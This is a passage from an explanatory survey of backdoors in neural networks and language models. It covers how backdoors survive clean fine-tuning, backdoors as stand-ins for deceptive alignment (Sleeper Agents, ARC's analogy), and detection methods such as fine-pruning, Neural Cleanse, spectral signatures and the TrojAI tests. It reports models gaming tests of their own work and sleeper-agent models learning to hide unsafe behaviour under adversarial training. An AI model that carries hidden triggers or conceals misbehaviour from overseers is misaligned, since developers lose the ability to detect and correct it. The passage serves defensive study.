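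The length of the retraining also matters. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in a copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, that was halfway through pretraining. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly declined.

Souly and colleagues found that how quickly a backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, although every version worked almost perfectly at the start. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. How well a backdoor works initially is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them, though they suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove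 some backdoors.

A backdoor can fade even while the poisoned examples are still in the training data. Clarke and colleagues retrained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. In most runs, the model learned the backdoor and then lost it completely in later passes over the data.

These results suggest that a backdoor's survival depends on whether the user retrains the layers that detect the trigger, how long she trains them, and whether her data changes how the model responds to the trigger. Retraining all the layers is not enough to remove the backdoor if the training is short and the data is unrelated to the trigger.

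### Clean training in language models

Developers train language models further after pretraining to turn the raw model into an assistant or an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then followed the backdoor through three such stages, all with clean data. They trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better, and finally by rewarding it for completing command-line tasks that a program could check.

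The figures below are averages over three training runs with the more effective trigger. As before, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Parameters | After pretraining (%) | After example answers (%) | After answer pairs (%) | After rewarded tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
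| 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |

The backdoor became far more visible after the first stage of clean training, and the two later stages hardly changed its success rate. Hu and colleagues explain that a raw model has not yet learned the conversation format used in their tests. Once clean training teaches the model to issue commands in that format, the planted association can appear in its output. Someone who tested the raw model and found little could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe to build on.

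No layer was frozen in the first two stages, so frozen layers did not preserve the backdoor there as they had preserved the Swedish one. But the clean training was short. For the largest model, all three stages together took about 4 processor-days, compared with 72 for pretraining. The clean data also taught the model to use a command line, and none of it contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger.

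Hu and colleagues also compared two styles of poisoned text. After the same clean training, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with the other. They suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not erase something the model has learned as a fact. Larger models may also be better at retaining a rare association through later training, which would explain why the success rate rose with model size.

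Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Many developers now train models on higher-quality text between pretraining and the later stages, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that phase.

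### Backdoors as stand-ins for hidden aims

Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker might plant one. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, plant backdoors themselves to study what would happen if a model hid its aims during training. AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast episode with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, calls this the study of "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers create models that misbehave to learn how the misbehaviour arises and whether they can remove it.

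In the best-known example, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), deliberately backdoored language models kept their hidden behaviour through standard safety training (recounted in Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025). A replication with two Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, got less consistent results. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and whether the examples used to plant it were derived from step-by-step reasoning. Such examples seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of the original finding.

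The worry behind this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training on purpose so that it could behave differently later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored network, and any clue that training is over to the trigger. In a talk of the same title on the same research, Hilton (2024) explains the motive, which is that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on familiar inputs but guarantee little about the worst case. The user in *BadNets* has much the same problem when she has only a validation set.

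Experiments with planted backdoors can show that a training method fails to remove a hidden behaviour that is known to be there. This is useful to developers who would otherwise have to assume that the method works. The experiments cannot show how likely a model is to develop hidden aims that nobody planted, or that such aims would be equally hard to remove. Someone chose the planted behaviour and its trigger, and trained the model on examples of both. In deceptive alignment, ordinary training produces the behaviour, and its own reasoning determines when the model acts on it. If results vary between one planted backdoor and another, they are a weak basis for predicting behaviour that nobody planted.

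ARC ran into this difference when it turned the analogy into a mathematical game. An attacker chooses an original function f. Chance then picks a trigger, and the attacker chooses a second function f\* that behaves differently on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and has to tell which. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can do this with high confidence if and only if

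ε is small compared with 1/d

where d, the VC dimension, measures how many random examples it takes to learn functions of the kind in question. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

Any bad behaviour that survives ordinary training should meet the condition, because if ε were larger, f and f\* would differ often enough during training for the training to remove it. ARC nevertheless considers the winning strategy unlikely to carry over to deceptively aligned models. The strategy is to train several new models on samples of the suspect model's behaviour and see whether they disagree with it on the input in question. This works because random samples are unlikely to include a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptively aligned model's trigger would not be random, and training new models might produce the same deception again.

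### When clean data sharpens a trigger

Some recent experiments fall between an attacker's backdoor and behaviour that arises by itself. Clarke and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, a safety measure in which developers who train a model on examples of unwanted behaviour add an instruction that openly asks for that behaviour. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent, but the instruction could become a trigger.

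Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 970 examples. At first, every example included a particular instruction and showed the model gaming the test of its own work. After this training, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers, given without the instruction, leaving only about 194 bad examples. The rate under the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at about 4.5%.

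The kind of clean data mattered. When they used general instructions in place of the matching answers, the rate was 9.7%. With maths word problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Their regression model, which the previous section described in words, gives the strength of the triggered behaviour as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (matching except for the trigger). The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000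 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

These experiments show that a model can learn from clean data when to misbehave. They mixed clean and poisoned data in a single round of training, so they do not show that retraining a downloaded model on clean data strengthens a backdoor already in it. In another test, fine-tuning on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every prompt. Adding a trigger to that advice and mixing in general instruction data confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger, where it is harder to find.

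Clarke and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data suppressed a model's misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

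## How backdoors are searched for and removed

A validation set doesn't reveal a backdoor, because none of its images contain the trigger. The defender can't add the trigger, since she doesn't know what it looks like and there are far too many candidates to try. Even a 4-by-4 patch in one fixed corner of a greyscale image, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁶ possible patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. She also doesn't know where the trigger goes, which class it makes the network predict, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

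A defender who has the network can search it for a backdoor. In 2017 Gu and colleagues suggested looking for "sections of the network that are never activated during validation" and inspecting what those sections do. They expected this to be difficult, because the behaviour of any trained network is hard to explain.

### Removing quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this idea into a defence. All three are also authors of the 2019 version of *BadNets*. Their method removes the neurons that clean inputs barely activate, without trying to find out what those neurons do. The defender

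1. runs clean validation inputs through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer;
2. removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal;
3. stops when accuracy falls below a limit she has set;
4. fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning first removes neurons that no input activates, then those that only the trigger activates, and finally those that the network needs for its ordinary work, at which point accuracy drops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working after they removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A real defender has no trigger to test with, so she can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working and has to continue until accuracy drops. Fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy.

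Fine-tuning alone is less reliable, because the backdoor's neurons are mostly inactive on clean data, so training on that data can leave them unchanged. The table gives attack success rates for a face-recognition network triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign network triggered by a Post-it note.

| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
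|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and raised it by 2.4 points on traffic signs. The backdoor probably accounts for only part of the 28.8% attack success rate that remained on traffic signs. That attack aimed for any wrong label, and Liu and colleagues measured its success as the share of clean accuracy that the network loses when the trigger appears. By the same measure, the network trained on clean data in *BadNets* lost about 9% when a yellow square covered part of the sign.

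Fine-pruning, which prunes a network and then fine-tunes it, requires the network's weights, some clean labelled data and the means to train a network. The fine-tuning took only a few minutes on the hardware Liu and colleagues used. They built a backdoor that survived pruning alone. Fine-pruning eliminated or weakened this backdoor too, but they could not rule out a different backdoor that would survive both steps. They tested only convolutional networks.

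### Reconstructing the trigger

Fine-pruning doesn't reveal whether the network had a backdoor. Trigger inversion is meant to detect one by reconstructing the trigger from the network. The best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one class. Normally, it takes a large change to make a network label pictures of every other digit as "7". If the network has a backdoor leading to "7", a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. The defender can therefore look for a backdoor by calculating, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the network assign all images to that class.

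A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying it to a clean image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a candidate class yₜ, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|, over the clean images x

Here f(x′) is the network's output, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the network labels the patched image yₜ. The quantity |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Minimising the first term makes the patch work, while minimising the second keeps it small. The method adjusts λ, which sets the balance between them, so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The search resembles training, except that it changes the patch instead of the weights.

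The defender then checks whether any class has an abnormally small patch. She finds the median patch size, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, the MAD. Each class gets a score:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The method flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, Wang and colleagues planted a 16-pixel trigger in a digit classifier and recovered a patch of size 12 in the same place. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the patches for the other nine digits had sizes 44, 50, 54, 58, 62, 64, 70, 74 and 80. The median of all ten is 60 and the MAD is 10. The patch of size 12 has an index of 48/14.8, or about 3.2, so the method flags its class. The next smallest patch has an index of only 1.1.

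The highest index was above 3 in each of six backdoored networks and below 2 in each of the clean versions. The method also flagged some classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition network. The defender needs the network's weights, a set of correctly labelled images and considerable computing power. Checking all 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, although a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

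A recovered patch also helps to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took a sample of each network's training images, usually a tenth of them, and put the patch on a fifth of the sample while keeping the correct labels. They then fine-tuned the network for one pass over the sample. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. When they used only clean images, the rate stayed above 93% in the four networks with backdoors of the *BadNets* type. Liu and colleagues had erased a backdoor by fine-tuning alone in the same kind of face-recognition network as one of these four. The difference may be because they trained until the results settled instead of stopping after one pass, although the triggers differed too.

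The recovered patch can differ from the attacker's trigger. In two networks from the Purdue group, the patch was less than a fifth of the trigger's size, looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. It still worked, because a network can respond to patterns that its attacker never used.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the trigger is a small, fixed patch that sends images of any class to one target class. The stop-sign attack in *BadNets* doesn't quite fit this assumption, because its trigger had to work only on stop signs. Searching every pair of classes separately can find such triggers, but it multiplies the work by the number of classes. The attacked network also had only three classes, which gives the outlier test very little to compare. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that look for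 a fixed pattern also miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. According to Abbasi and colleagues, they also miss triggers that differ from one image to the next.

### Screening the training data

Someone who trains her own network on other people's data can look for the poison instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images stand out inside a trained network even when their pixels look ordinary. A network that has learned to rely on the trigger amplifies it, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones with the same label. Their method has five steps:

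1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the list of numbers R(xᵢ) that a late layer produces for each image xᵢ, and calculate their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these lists vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)², which is high if the image lies far from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

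The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images, the method discards 375 images per class, including at least 3,500 clean ones in total. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, staying at about 92% to 93%. In one typical case, the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for a network trained on clean data.

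Tran and colleagues also proved when this kind of separation must work. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class, it is enough that

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μ's are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. At 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The guarantee therefore gets harder to meet as the share of poison shrinks, which is a problem if attackers need only a fixed number of examples in a growing dataset. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the groups are closer together.

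Screening the training data doesn't help a buyer who receives only the weights, because the attacker keeps the poisoned examples. In the outsourcing scenario, the user has her own copy of the training data, but it is clean because the trainer adds the poison after receiving the data. Gu and colleagues made the same objection in 2019, noting that screening needs backdoored examples as well as clean ones. They also criticised fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse for requiring the user to retrain the network and for offering no provable security, although Neural Cleanse needs retraining only to remove a backdoor, not to detect one.

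The method suits people who collect training data from many sources, and researchers still use it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models trained on computer code. Every attack tested in that paper succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### The TrojAI tests

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, the IARPA programme that produced the 2026 report by Reese and colleagues. It began in 2020 and simulated the situation of a buyer who has a finished model but did not control its training. For each round, the testers published some models for research teams to practise on and kept others hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran them on the hidden models, using machines without internet access.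 The teams could not inspect the hidden models or adjust a detector while it ran.

The testers built 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

| Type of model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as detecting malware | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error) | 1,912 |
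| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

The teams mostly used either trigger inversion or weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running any inputs through it. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion needed much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

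How the testers made the models also affected the results. In early rounds they trained image classifiers from scratch, so even clean models had very different weights. Later they added backdoors to pre-trained models, which changed their weights very little. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection easier in some ways, particularly for weight analysis. A buyer may not have closely related models to compare with.

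False alarms were a major problem throughout. When a detector finds a patch that makes a model fail, an attacker may have planted the weakness, but the model may also be badly trained or vulnerable to adversarial examples. To make these cases easier to tell apart, the testers made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. False alarms persisted anyway, and they may well be more common in models without this preparation.

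Some of these alarms point to real weaknesses. The programme found that models nobody has tampered with often develop "natural" backdoors, the unplanned shortcuts described earlier, and that detectors can help to find and fix them. Wang and colleagues had made a similar argument about the classes that Neural Cleanse flagged even though they had no planted backdoor. Those classes were easier to attack than the others. Such a weakness matters to a buyer deciding whether a model is safe to use, even if nobody planted it.

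Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and even when the teams used the same general approach for both, adapting it took significant work.

From 2022 the programme also studied how to remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove one completely without harming the model's normal performance. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. If the model was clean, the attempt reduces its accuracy for no benefit. The near-zero success rates in the earlier papers are compatible with this conclusion, because those researchers had planted or obtained the triggers and could check that they no longer worked, which a real defender cannot do.

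### How well researchers test defences

Most published defences have faced much easier tests than TrojAI. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Most tests used visible patches and false labels. Researchers rarely tried poisoned examples with correct labels or an attacker who knew about the defence, and they almost never reported how much time and memory a defence needed.

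Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing representative defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Performance varied substantially with the set-up, and some defences did much worse on harder data and against subtler attacks than their original papers had reported. Tran and colleagues tested their defence only on CIFAR-10 with small visible marks, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works on larger images or against other triggers.

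In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model and under further cryptographic assumptions, even examining the weights does not help.

### Language models

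Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images. Neural Cleanse improves a patch by changing its pixels in tiny steps, but words can't be changed gradually, so the same search doesn't work directly on a prompt. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues say that the subtlety of such attacks and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for current large language models.

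One exception came from a round of their own tests that began in April 2024. The testers had trained language models to give a set response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", but the models had also learned to predict the phrase itself. Given only "mercury", they continued with "laboratory thermometer", which rarely follows it in ordinary text. This made the backdoor very easy to detect, because an oddly high probability for an unusual phrase reveals the trigger. The method works only if the trigger is a fixed series of words that the model has learned to produce as well as recognise.

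The testers then made the behaviour less predictable. They trained models to answer a question correctly and, when the trigger phrase was present, to follow the answer with an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The models wrote new advertisements that were not in their training data. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but a defender could no longer look for one exact response.

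Screening the training data has had problems too. Reese and colleagues describe a study of models trained on pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple checks for unusual data did not prevent it. Developers often use adversarial training, in which they provoke a model into misbehaving and train it not to. Reese and colleagues report that this sometimes taught the "sleeper agent" models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour without removing it.

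TrojAI's pessimism about finding backdoors in language models rests more on the size of the search and on published attacks than on extensive testing. Large language models made up only 1% of the models in the programme, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The failures so far do not show that detection is impossible, and some backdoors in the April 2024 round were easy to find. But a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean, because it covers only the kinds of trigger it was designed to look for. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs and outputs, and continued monitoring during use.
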